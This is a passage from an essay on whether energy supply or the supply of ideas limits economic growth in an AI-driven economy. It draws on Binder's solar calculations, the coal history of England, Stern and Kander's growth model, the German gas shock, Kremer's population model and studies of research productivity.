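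Copper would get harder to mine before it ran out. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore that is about 0.15 per cent copper, which would take roughly three times as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though. It conducts less well, but an aluminium wire that carries the same current weighs half as much, and the Earth's crust contains far more aluminium than people could use.

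### Heat and other physical limits

Making a material takes a minimum amount of energy, however intelligent AI becomes. Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore, for example, takes a minimum set by their chemical bonds. Deutsch's example of turning hydrogen into gold has the same kind of limit. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. If every material in the solar installation with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line took only the minimum to make, the payback time would fall from about ten days to about three. Engineers could shorten it further only by using less material or different materials. Solar fields also produce nothing at night, so one that robots finish at sunset would not start generating until morning.

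Heat limits total energy use. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that energy from nuclear fusion or fossil fuels adds to the heat from the sun, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, and the heat it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. An extra 1 per cent of heat therefore raises that temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent. At an average of 288 kelvin (15°C), this is about 0.7°C, before counting effects such as extra water vapour that would add to the warming. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1,200 TW, about 67 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level after about six doublings, which would take six years if it doubles every year and about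 three months if it doubles every 16 days.

By the same calculation, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water after about 14 doublings. This would take more than 900 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, and about 14 years if it doubled every year. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) similarly finds that 1 per cent annual growth would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Waste heat therefore hardly matters as a limit at today's growth rates, but it would become urgent within a decade or so of an industrial explosion.

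Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Covering all land with Binder's panels would provide about 6,000 TW, over 300 times today's energy use, though the practical total would be lower because people would presumably want some of the land for other things. The 80,000 Hours interview similarly estimates that capturing 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could provide a million watts per person, compared with about 2,000 now. Altman's "wildly abundant" energy is therefore physically possible on Earth. Growth beyond that would have to come from using energy more efficiently or from moving industry into space. Shulman suggests starting with computer chips, since they can send their results back by radio.

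### How much such calculations can prove

Epoch AI recommends this kind of work, which it calls *exploratory engineering*. Researchers pick a technology that nobody can build yet, such as a self-copying space probe, and work out in detail how someone could build it. Epoch AI also wants them to state what AI they assume, such as a billion AI workers as good as human experts, and to estimate how long the job would take. It knows of only one public example that does both, Binder's solar calculation, and would like to see more that vary the assumptions about AI.

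The method has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before they did. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these examples because they succeeded, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failures. It also thinks the method is better at showing that a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky, for example, could not have used his equation to work out when a rocket would first reach space.

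The same is true of Binder's figures. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series. The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He disputes only the idea that growth would stay slow after full automation.

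Binder also argues that a few tasks only people could do would not limit production much. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, those who had done the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But this argument, like the highest ceilings in Benjamin Jones's model, assumes that people lose no skill when they change tasks.

### Chips, customers and permission

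The solar calculation shows only that energy need not stop an economy from doubling in weeks. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire, and Binder thinks they could well be the tighter limit. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that production of the most advanced chips could limit overall growth because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so people could make up for long delays by building more chip factories in advance. He added that he had not looked into it in detail.

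His reply works for averages, but delays could still make chips a weak link. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for the simplest case, in which all new equipment starts working only after a delay of τ (tau) years:

g = k × e^(−gτ)

Here k is the growth rate without any delay. If k is 20 a year, the economy doubles every 13 days. With a delay of one year, g drops to 2.2, and doubling takes almost four months. Making the equipment twice as productive raises g only to 2.7. If chip factories took a year to build and nobody could build them ahead of demand, the doubling time would be closer to four months than to 13 days, however good the solar panels were. Input-output tables are also poor at finding such problems, because they combine thousands of products into each industry. For example, the total sales of the machinery industry don't show that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes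 all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Another reader asked who would buy this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Ordinary consumption could absorb the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, demand would have to come from another source, and one commenter suggested arms races.

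Finally, people would have to allow this construction, and in 2025 and 2026 they built power plants far more slowly than would be possible under any of these calculations. Binder expects regulation to slow the explosion but not prevent it, because the profits would be enormous and any country that refused to allow the construction would fall behind one that did. Shulman makes the same argument in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks the United Arab Emirates, for example, would allow construction that the United States had banned if doing so could make its people a hundred times richer.

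A small country that welcomes robot factories still needs an initial supply of robots and chips. If many countries can make them, Binder and Shulman are probably right that someone would go ahead. But if advanced chips continue to depend on a few companies, the governments of the countries where those companies operate could refuse to export them, so permission from the Emirates would not be enough.

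## Historical evidence on energy as a limit

If energy limits progress, the effect should be easiest to see in England between the 1560s and the 1850s. Energy use in England and Wales rose 28-fold in that period, and coal provided nearly all of the increase. Over the same period, England moved from the edge of the European economy to its centre.

### Coal measured in acres

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that the supply of land limited every economy before coal. Food for workers, fodder for horses, wool, leather and firewood all came from the land, as did the charcoal that ironworks burned, so using more land for sheep left less for grain or wood. Wrigley notes on the economics website VoxEU that plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, which limited how much energy the land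 could supply. Because land was limited, Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded that growth would eventually stop.

Wrigley estimates that replacing England's coal with wood would have required 2 to 3 million acres of woodland in 1700 and 11 million, more than a third of the country, in 1800. These figures depend on how much wood an acre yields. In a later book, *The Path to Sustained Growth*, he allows two acres per ton of coal, about twice as many as before, which gives 22 million acres for 1800. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, estimates that the woodland needed at that time would have covered all of England. By the 1850s, England mined about 52 million tons a year, and even at one acre per ton, replacing that coal would have required woodland 1.6 times the area of the country.

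| Decade | Coal's share of energy use | Energy per head (gigajoules a year) | Energy per head from everything except coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 11% | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| 1700s | 50% | 29.6 | 14.9 |
| 1750s | 61% | 35.1 | 13.7 |
| 1800s | 79% | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| 1850s | 92% | 96.5 | 7.7 |

The population of England and Wales grew about sixfold over this period while the land stayed the same, and energy per head from food, fodder, wood, wind and water fell by more than half. Coal caused part of the fall, because people who could buy it stopped burning wood. Colonies also gave Britain the use of extra land, but *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization* finds that coal generally relieved the land shortage more than trade did.

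The acreage figures show that people could not have produced that much heat and iron with wood, but not how well they would have lived without coal. Fuel would have been more expensive, so people would have used less and wasted less.

Warde also disputes that there was a wood shortage, which was the starting point of Simon's account of coal. The supply of firewood rose slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century. Coal spread because it was cheaper. A miner could dig more fuel in an hour than a woodcutter could cut, and a wagon of coal carried more heat than a wagon of damp, loosely stacked wood.

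### Whether coal or knowledge came first

In his summary on VoxEU, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that eighteenth-century Britain had unusually cheap coal and unusually expensive labour, so it paid to invent machines that burned coal to save labour. The same machine might not be worth using in a country where wages were lower relative to the price of coal. For example, a machine that burns a ton of coal to save ten days' work saves twice its fuel cost if a day's wage buys a fifth of a ton, but only half its fuel cost if a day's wage buys a twentieth.

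France provides some evidence for this, because it had access to the ideas. In the 1780s the French government backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy, with plenty of capital and experienced English engineers. It failed because coal was too expensive. An English exile brought the design of the spinning jenny to France in 1771, yet by the late 1780s France had 900 jennies and England had more than 20,000. Workers turned the jenny by hand, so this comparison supports Allen's point about wages but is not evidence about coal.

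The wage figures are the weaker half of Allen's argument. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, admires Allen's work but doubts the theory. The historian Judy Stephenson later found that London building contractors kept part of what earlier researchers had counted as wages, so the workers earned perhaps 20 to 30 per cent less than the standard figures.

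Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives knowledge more weight than energy. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) he argues that Britain led the Industrial Revolution because it had an "Industrial Enlightenment", a widespread belief that science and experiment could improve production, and enough skilled craftsmen to make the new designs work. The steam engine depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure, which had nothing to do with coal mines. Inventors of the period also developed the marine chronometer, chlorine bleaching and the smallpox vaccine, and cheap fuel explains none of them. Deirdre McCloskey similarly gives most of the credit to a new respect for merchants and inventors.

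Warde answers that the British were not especially inventive. They brought in miners from Germany, silk workers from Italy and engineers from France. In his view, they became experts in coal because they had so much of it.

The steam engine shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Mines flooded at depths of 90 to 150 feet, and most British coal lay deeper. Thomas Newcomen's engine could pump the water out, but it burned so much fuel that it was economical only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Flooded coal mines therefore gave inventors a reason to build the engine, cheap coal let them run it while they improved it, and the engine let miners reach more coal. Early engines burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By the mid-nineteenth century, engines needed only two pounds. Each ton of coal therefore produced about 22 times as much work, while coal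 use had risen about 20-fold since 1700. For steam power at least, better knowledge contributed about as much as more fuel. But most coal was used for heating, where efficiency improved less.

Places that had only one of the two inputs provide a better test. People in medieval China burned coal without starting an industrial revolution. The Dutch had skills, commerce and peat but little coal, and Wrigley thinks that a shortage of energy eventually held them back. A handful of countries can't settle the question, since they also differed in many other ways. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared several hundred European cities. Cities near coalfields grew faster from about 1800, and closeness to coal accounts for at least 60 per cent of the growth of city populations between 1750 and 1900. The coal had always been there, so it had this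 effect only once people knew how to use it. But the study measures where people settled, and without coal some of them would presumably have settled and worked somewhere else.

*Energy, history, and the humanities* (Turnbull, 2021) criticises histories that explain industrialisation by coal alone. The evidence from cities supports both Turnbull and Wrigley, because coal and the knowledge of how to use it each seem to have had little effect without the other.

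### Energy that matters less as it becomes plentiful

Energy could have been a severe limit in 1800 and a minor one today. Stern and Kander (2011) show how in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, using a growth model they fitted to Swedish data. In the model, output depends on V, a combination of labour and capital, and F, the flow of useful energy services.

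Y = (a × V^θ + b × F^θ)^(1/θ)

Here a and b are fixed weights, and θ depends on σ as in Benjamin Jones's model. F is energy services, the quantity of energy multiplied by its quality (electricity counts for more than firewood) and by the technology for using it. Stern and Kander estimate σ between V and F at 0.64 to 0.69. Because σ is below 1, growth eventually stops if energy services stay fixed, however productive workers become.

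With σ in this range, energy takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper. If energy services grow tenfold relative to labour and capital, spending on energy falls by about two-thirds relative to everything else. In Sweden, the value of energy fell from around 90 per cent of GDP in 1800 to just above 10 per cent in 2000. The early figure is so high because it includes food, fodder and firewood, much of which people produced for themselves and GDP did not count. A 1 per cent increase in energy services would have raised total output by about half a per cent in 1800, but by only about a tenth of a per cent in 2000.

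Stern and Kander then used the model to estimate what would have happened if particular things had stayed as they were in 1800.

| What stays fixed from 1800 | GDP per head in 1900, compared with the model's actual path | GDP per head in 2000, compared with the model's actual path |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of energy | 69% | 42% |
| Quality of energy | 100% | 79% |
| Technology for using energy | 35% | 24% |
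| All three | 19% | 1% |
| Technology that makes labour more productive | 117% | 33% |
| Savings rate | 85% | 68% |

If all three energy factors had stayed fixed, Swedes in 2000 would have been poorer than Swedes in 1800, because four times as many people would have shared the same energy services. Fixing only the technology for using energy, which is a kind of knowledge, would have done more damage than fixing either of the others. Improvements in that technology provided about half of the growth in energy services over the two centuries. More physical energy, which is what Altman promises, provided about a third.

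These results are calculated from a model, and Stern and Kander call the scenarios unrealistic because people would have saved, invented and had children differently. The data on capital and labour begin only in 1850. The estimates also imply that labour became less productive in the late nineteenth century, so removing that change from the model makes people richer in 1900. Stern and Kander suspect their value for σ is slightly too high. Their later study, *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, attributes more than a third of growth between 1850 and 1950 to energy and better technology for using it, and most of the growth to other causes.

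### The dispute over cost shares

Energy now accounts for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of spending in most rich countries. Economists usually assume that an input's effect on output matches its share of costs, so 1 per cent more energy should raise output by between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent. The German physicist Reiner Kümmel estimates the increase at around half a per cent, using industrial data for Germany, Japan and the United States. He also finds that labour has a much smaller effect than its large cost share would suggest.

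Kümmel's explanation is that firms can't adjust their inputs as freely as the rule assumes. A factory already running its machines at full capacity can't use more electricity, and it can't replace its workers with electricity until someone builds suitable machines. Under these constraints, an input's cost share no longer equals its effect on output.

Kümmel's estimates imply that if energy takes 5 per cent of spending and 1 per cent more energy raises output by 0.5 per cent, an extra dollar spent on energy brings in ten dollars. That is hard to explain, because firms would buy more energy until the return fell. Kümmel can reply that they would need new machines as well, but then the ten dollars is the return on machines and energy together. Abundant energy would not raise output by much unless people also built the machines to use it.

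The effects of energy and ideas on growth are hard to separate statistically, because energy use, machinery and output have mostly grown together. Suppose output, energy and capital all grow by 3 per cent a year and labour by 1 per cent. If each input is weighted by its share of costs, at 5 per cent for energy, 30 for capital and 65 for labour, the inputs explain 1.7 points of growth, and the other 1.3 count as technical progress. If energy instead gets a weight of 50 per cent, capital 40 and labour 10, the inputs explain 2.8 points, leaving only 0.2. Both sets of weights fit the data, but the second attributes to energy much of the growth that the first attributes to ideas.

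Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr's *Accounting for growth* (2005) modeled American economic growth using *useful work*, the energy that actually moves or heats something after losses in engines and furnaces. The model reproduced growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost no unexplained technical progress, which it could not do using raw energy. But useful work is raw energy multiplied by the efficiency of the machines, and efficiency is largely a result of technical progress. The finding therefore supports energy and knowledge together as an explanation for growth better than it supports energy alone.

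Economists have also tried to work out which comes first. A test of *Granger causality* asks whether past changes in energy use help to predict output better than past output does by itself. David Stern's tests on American data found that energy helps to explain GDP once the measure allows for its quality. Jakob Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, found that changes in coal production had no significant effect on British productivity growth between 1700 and 1915, after allowing for innovation. (Stern and Kander reply that expanding coal use itself took innovation, so allowing for innovation could hide coal's effect.)

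In 2014 Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and Stern reviewed the many studies of whether energy use affects output or output affects energy use, allowing for the false positives that small samples tend to produce. They found no reliable effect across the studies as a whole. The one result that held up was an effect of output on energy use, in studies that took account of energy prices. Richer people buy more energy, so any comparison of trends would make energy look more productive than it is.

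### Sudden shortages as a test

A sudden shortage avoids part of this problem, because a war or an embargo cuts supply for reasons other than weak demand. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, world oil production fell by about 8 per cent and the price roughly quadrupled. American economic output fell by about 3 per cent from its peak to a low point in early 1975. The economist James Hamilton reported in 1983 that a sharp rise in the oil price had come before all but one of the American recessions since the Second World War.

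This supports Kümmel less than it first appears to. American energy use fell by about 5 per cent between 1973 and 1975, which on his estimates should cut output by 2.5 per cent, but recessions also reduce energy use, and other things went wrong at the same time. American price controls produced queues at petrol stations instead of letting prices direct fuel to its most valuable uses. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson argued in 1997 that higher interest rates caused much of the downturn, though Hamilton disputed this. The oil price also rose more than fourfold between 2002 and 2008, yet the American economy grew for most of that time.

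Germany's loss of Russian gas is a cleaner test, because economists published their predictions in advance. In 2021 Germany got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of its energy. In March 2022 a group of economists predicted that losing the Russian supply would cost 1 to 3 per cent of output in the first year. Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), two of whom belonged to the first group, explain in *The Power of Substitution* that the disagreement was mostly about σ.

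The table shows how much output falls when gas is cut by 20 per cent and all other inputs stay the same. Gas made up about 1 per cent of German spending.

| σ | Loss if gas is 1% of spending | Loss if gas is 2% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If nothing can replace gas, a fifth of the economy stops, however little gas costs. Even a very slight ability to replace it prevents most of that loss. Many factory managers were probably right that their own process could not run without gas, but a country has more options than a factory. A glassmaker switched a furnace to fuel oil, and chemical firms could import ammonia instead of making it.

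Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years; industry used 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. Production in the most energy-intensive industries fell by up to 20 per cent, yet total industrial production declined only slightly. GDP grew by 1.9 per cent over 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

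Germany's economy grew by 1.9 per cent in 2022, but it might have grown faster without the shock. In November 2021 the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, had forecast 4.6 per cent. The shortfall of 2.7 points is near the top of the 1 to 3 per cent range, although shortages of parts and general inflation contributed to it. Some economists put the first-year loss at about 4 per cent, which is still far below 12 per cent. The lasting effect may be smaller, as the IMF (2023) estimated that high energy prices would lower Germany's potential output by around 1¼ per cent.

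The outcome also depended on policy and on other countries. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such predictions assume governments let prices encourage people to save gas. Germany also bought gas that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match European prices for liquefied gas, and both suffered power cuts. A worldwide shortage would have been much harder to escape.

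Over a longer period the German figures fit Kümmel's estimates poorly. Total energy use fell by about an eighth between 2021 and 2023, which on his figures should have cut output by around 6 per cent. Output was about 1 per cent higher. (Part of the fall came from closing nuclear plants, because the statistics count the heat they waste as energy use.)

The losses from a shortage are also a poor guide to the gains from abundance. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05, losing a fifth of the gas reduces output by 2.7 per cent, but by Jones and Tonetti's formula an infinite supply would raise output by only 0.05 per cent. Both figures apply over months. Over decades, people can invent new uses for energy, which would make the gains from abundance larger.

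### Rich countries since the 1970s

Over those decades, energy use per person in rich countries did not rise. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American energy use per person peaked in 1979 at the equivalent of a constant 12 kilowatts and had fallen to a little over 9 by 2023. Real income per person more than doubled between 1973 and 2023, so energy use per dollar of output fell by about two-thirds. Britain's energy use per person fell even further while its income roughly doubled.

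J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who works on nanotechnology, sees the end of growth in energy use per head as a disaster. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* he writes that the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7 per cent a year for some three centuries, with 3 per cent coming from population, 2 per cent from efficiency and 2 per cent from more energy per head. He calls this trend the Henry Adams curve, after the American historian, and argues that growth in energy per head stopped in the 1970s because of regulation, hostility to energy use and the failure to expand nuclear power. He also compares the predictions of mid-century science fiction with what happened. Computers and communications met or exceeded expectations, while technologies that needed a lot of energy, such as flying cars and space travel, mostly disappointed.

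American productivity growth recovered for a decade without the growth in energy use per head that Hall considers essential. Output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only about 1.5 per cent a year over the next two decades, a slowdown whose timing fits his argument. But between 1995 and 2005 it grew by about 3 per cent a year while energy use per head stayed flat. Most economists credit computers and better-organised retailing for the recovery.

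France also fits his argument poorly. From the 1970s it built more than 50 nuclear reactors, which came to supply about three-quarters of its electricity, yet its growth slowed about as much as that of its neighbours. But France is a poor test of what much more energy would do, because it used nuclear power mainly to replace oil. Iceland is a closer test. With its hydroelectric and geothermal power, it uses about eight times as much electricity per head as Denmark, yet the two countries have similar incomes. Most of Iceland's electricity goes to aluminium smelters.

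On the other reading, people learned to do more with each unit of energy. New gas plants turn about 60 per cent of the energy in their fuel into electricity, where older steam plants managed about 35 per cent. LED lamps give the same light as filament bulbs with less than a fifth of the power. People also spend more of their income on services such as health care, which use little energy per dollar. Some of the apparent saving arises because rich countries now import goods that other countries use energy to make. This matters more for Britain than for the United States, and it can't account for most of the fall in energy per dollar.

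If American energy use per head had kept growing by 2 per cent a year from 1973, it would have reached about 32 kilowatts in 2023, 3.4 times the actual figure. As a rough calculation, suppose energy takes 6 per cent of spending and the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs (σ) is 0.675, as in one of Stern and Kander's estimates. Output would then be about 6 per cent higher, or about 14 per cent higher with unlimited energy, before counting any extra investment. Either gain would be considerable, but neither would come close to removing the limits on progress.

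Hall could object that this calculation values energy by what people do with it now. He argues that inventors never got to build the machines that very cheap energy would have made worthwhile, and nobody could have worked out the value of railways from the price of firewood. The history of coal partly supports him, since engineers needed decades of nearly free coal at the mines before they had a steam engine worth using elsewhere. But it also shows that cheap fuel lay unused in many places until someone thought of a way to use it.

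## Historical evidence on ideas as a limit

If a shortage of ideas held societies back, places with more people to think of them should have progressed faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this over a million years of history. (This is the Michael Kremer of the O-ring model.) He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

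growth rate of technology = k × population

Here k measures how inventive the average person is. Kremer also assumed, like Thomas Malthus, that for most of history people multiplied until the available technology could support no more of them. Under this assumption, better technology raised the population instead of average income, so historians can use population as a rough measure of technology, which nobody recorded. Together the two assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

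The prediction fits very well from 1500 to 1960. World population rose about sevenfold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25 to 2 per cent a year. Earlier growth was far slower, as the model predicts. Kremer estimates it at less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC and 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1.

A trend like this leads to an infinite population at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that date as Friday 13 November 2026. According to Open Philanthropy, their data went back 2,000 years, and Kremer extended the analysis to a million years. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s because people have fewer children as they get richer, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. Population is therefore no longer a useful measure of technology, but this is not evidence that the number of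 people no longer matters for producing ideas.

### Regions cut off by the sea

World history is a single time series in which many other things changed along with population, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans arrived, and the smallest the least advanced.

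The technological ranking of regions in 1500 was as Kremer predicted. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On small Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer also used the model to calculate how densely people should have lived in each region.

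| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer notes that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. But he knew the order before he built the test, and large regions have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

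Archaeologists and anthropologists have tested the same idea on smaller groups, with mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys showing that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tools better than population size does. More than two-thirds of all tests of the population theory have failed to support it.

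The evidence from Tasmania is disputed. Kremer wrote that Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, but a later archaeological review found that they went on making more complex things, including canoes and clothes. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites that review and adds an experiment in which each participant made paper planes after studying those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive rounds only when participants studied one person's planes, possibly because several were too much to remember. A short experiment can't settle what happens over thousands of years, but it shows that having more ideas is not enough if people can't pick out the good ones.

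### How good the population figures are

Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They admitted, for example, that they had almost nothing on which to base estimates for Germany before the late Middle Ages. They also preferred their figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they thought best described population growth, so using it to test for such a curve is circular.

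Ben Garfinkel examined these and other data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for the years from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend, and that it could equally have been a single jump.

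The older trend depends heavily on the population estimate used for around AD 1. Kremer's main source gives 170 million people, which implies growth of 0.037 per cent a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.061 per cent over the next 1,500. Another source in his appendix gives 256 million for AD 14, which implies that growth slowed from about 0.042 per cent a year before that date to 0.034 per cent after it.

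Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in the comments that the early figures are too poor to use, but he thought the better data since 1500 still show growth clearly accelerating over several centuries. A theory with separate jumps for farming and industry also needs more assumptions than one continuous trend. Both men could be right about the data, but neither position shows what caused the acceleration. More people also meant bigger markets and more specialised workers, which could raise output even if nobody had a new idea.

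Kremer's evidence concerns, at most, the world as a whole over very long periods, and he did not claim that populous countries invent more. China and India had many people but produced little research in the twentieth century, which he attributed to poverty and institutions, so k can vary a great deal from place to place. Small countries can also borrow ideas. Belgium is rich, he wrote, because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that others invented.

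### More researchers for the same progress

Economists can measure research effort directly for recent decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by *research productivity*, which is growth per effective researcher. The paper estimates the effective number by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, so it covers equipment as well as people.

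Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in research on crops and medicine and within most individual firms. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States, according to the blog Nintil.

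At the American rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same speed. That supports Altman's view that intelligence is scarce, because no country can keep doubling its number of scientists for long. Falling productivity also lowers the value of each additional researcher. A thousandfold increase in research effort is about ten doublings, which would keep growth steady for about 130 years. That would be an enormous benefit, but most of the extra researchers would only keep growth from slowing.

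The size of the decline does not show how much extra researchers would achieve. The chip industry is the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, yet more research there produced very large gains. Research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014 while transistor density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. In the whole economy, each doubling of effort came with about a third of a doubling of productivity, which matches the example with φ = −2 in the growth models.

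Both figures are doubtful for large changes. If research effort rose a millionfold and stayed there, the figure for the economy implies 100 times as many ideas in the long run, and the figure for chips implies 10³⁰ times the density, which would require transistors far smaller than atoms.

### What is getting harder to find

Part of the dispute is about how to measure progress. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asked why a constant percentage should count as constant progress. If one counts the transistors added to a chip with each doubling, rather than the doublings themselves, a researcher today achieves over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. The percentage is better for predicting growth rates but worse for judging how clever or useful the research is, and the word "harder" suggests both.

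Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by separating ideas from growth. They count patents as ideas and find that American firms get more patents from each unit of research than they used to. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this link has stayed fairly steady for four decades. The growth that patents don't account for has declined.

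If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a lack of ideas is slowing firms down, and more researchers would not fix it. But patents are a poor measure of ideas. Firms can split one invention into several patents or file patents mainly to block competitors, so the number of patents can rise while the number of useful ideas falls. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* also disputes that the nature of ideas is the cause of the slowdown.

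Falling research productivity has at least three possible explanations. The easy discoveries may be gone. Researchers may be waiting longer for something else they need, such as trial patients or official approval. Or firms may be slower to use what researchers find. Only the first implies that people need much more thinking to sustain progress, and even then Bloom and colleagues' measure can't separate thinking from equipment.

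### Scientists and buildings in Germany

Two disasters in Germany make it possible to separate the effect of losing scientists from the effect of losing buildings. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and few buildings, and others the reverse. Waldinger (2016) compared how the output of science departments changed after each kind of loss in *Bombs, brains, and science*.

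Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second only to the 48th. Bombed departments later recovered, but those that had lost scientists did not. Waldinger found that losing a star did much more damage, because stars attract other good scientists.

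So in the short run scientists mattered about four times as much as buildings. This is not very surprising, since pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending today and buildings only part of the rest. Departments recovered better from losing buildings because Germans rebuilt the laboratories, while most of the dismissed scientists never came back. A laboratory can be replaced within years if there is money, but a school of physics may take a generation to build. Still, a chemistry department with no laboratory would produce very little chemistry, however brilliant its staff, and many sciences now depend on machines far more expensive than anything in a German university in 1940.

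Scientists also need other people's results. The First World War and a later boycott cut German and Austrian scientists off from much of the world. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that output then fell among researchers who had relied on the newest foreign work, compared with those who had relied on work from home. These scientists were no less able than before, but they had lost access to ideas.

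All three kinds of loss have happened together in Ukraine since the Russian invasion. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that 22 per cent of top universities have suffered physical destruction, that about 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists now publish from foreign institutions, and that joint work with Russians has fallen by more than 40 per cent. The number of papers fell by only about 10 per cent, but papers often appear a year or more after the research, so some of the damage may not be visible yet.

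### Chemists who found room and mathematicians who didn't

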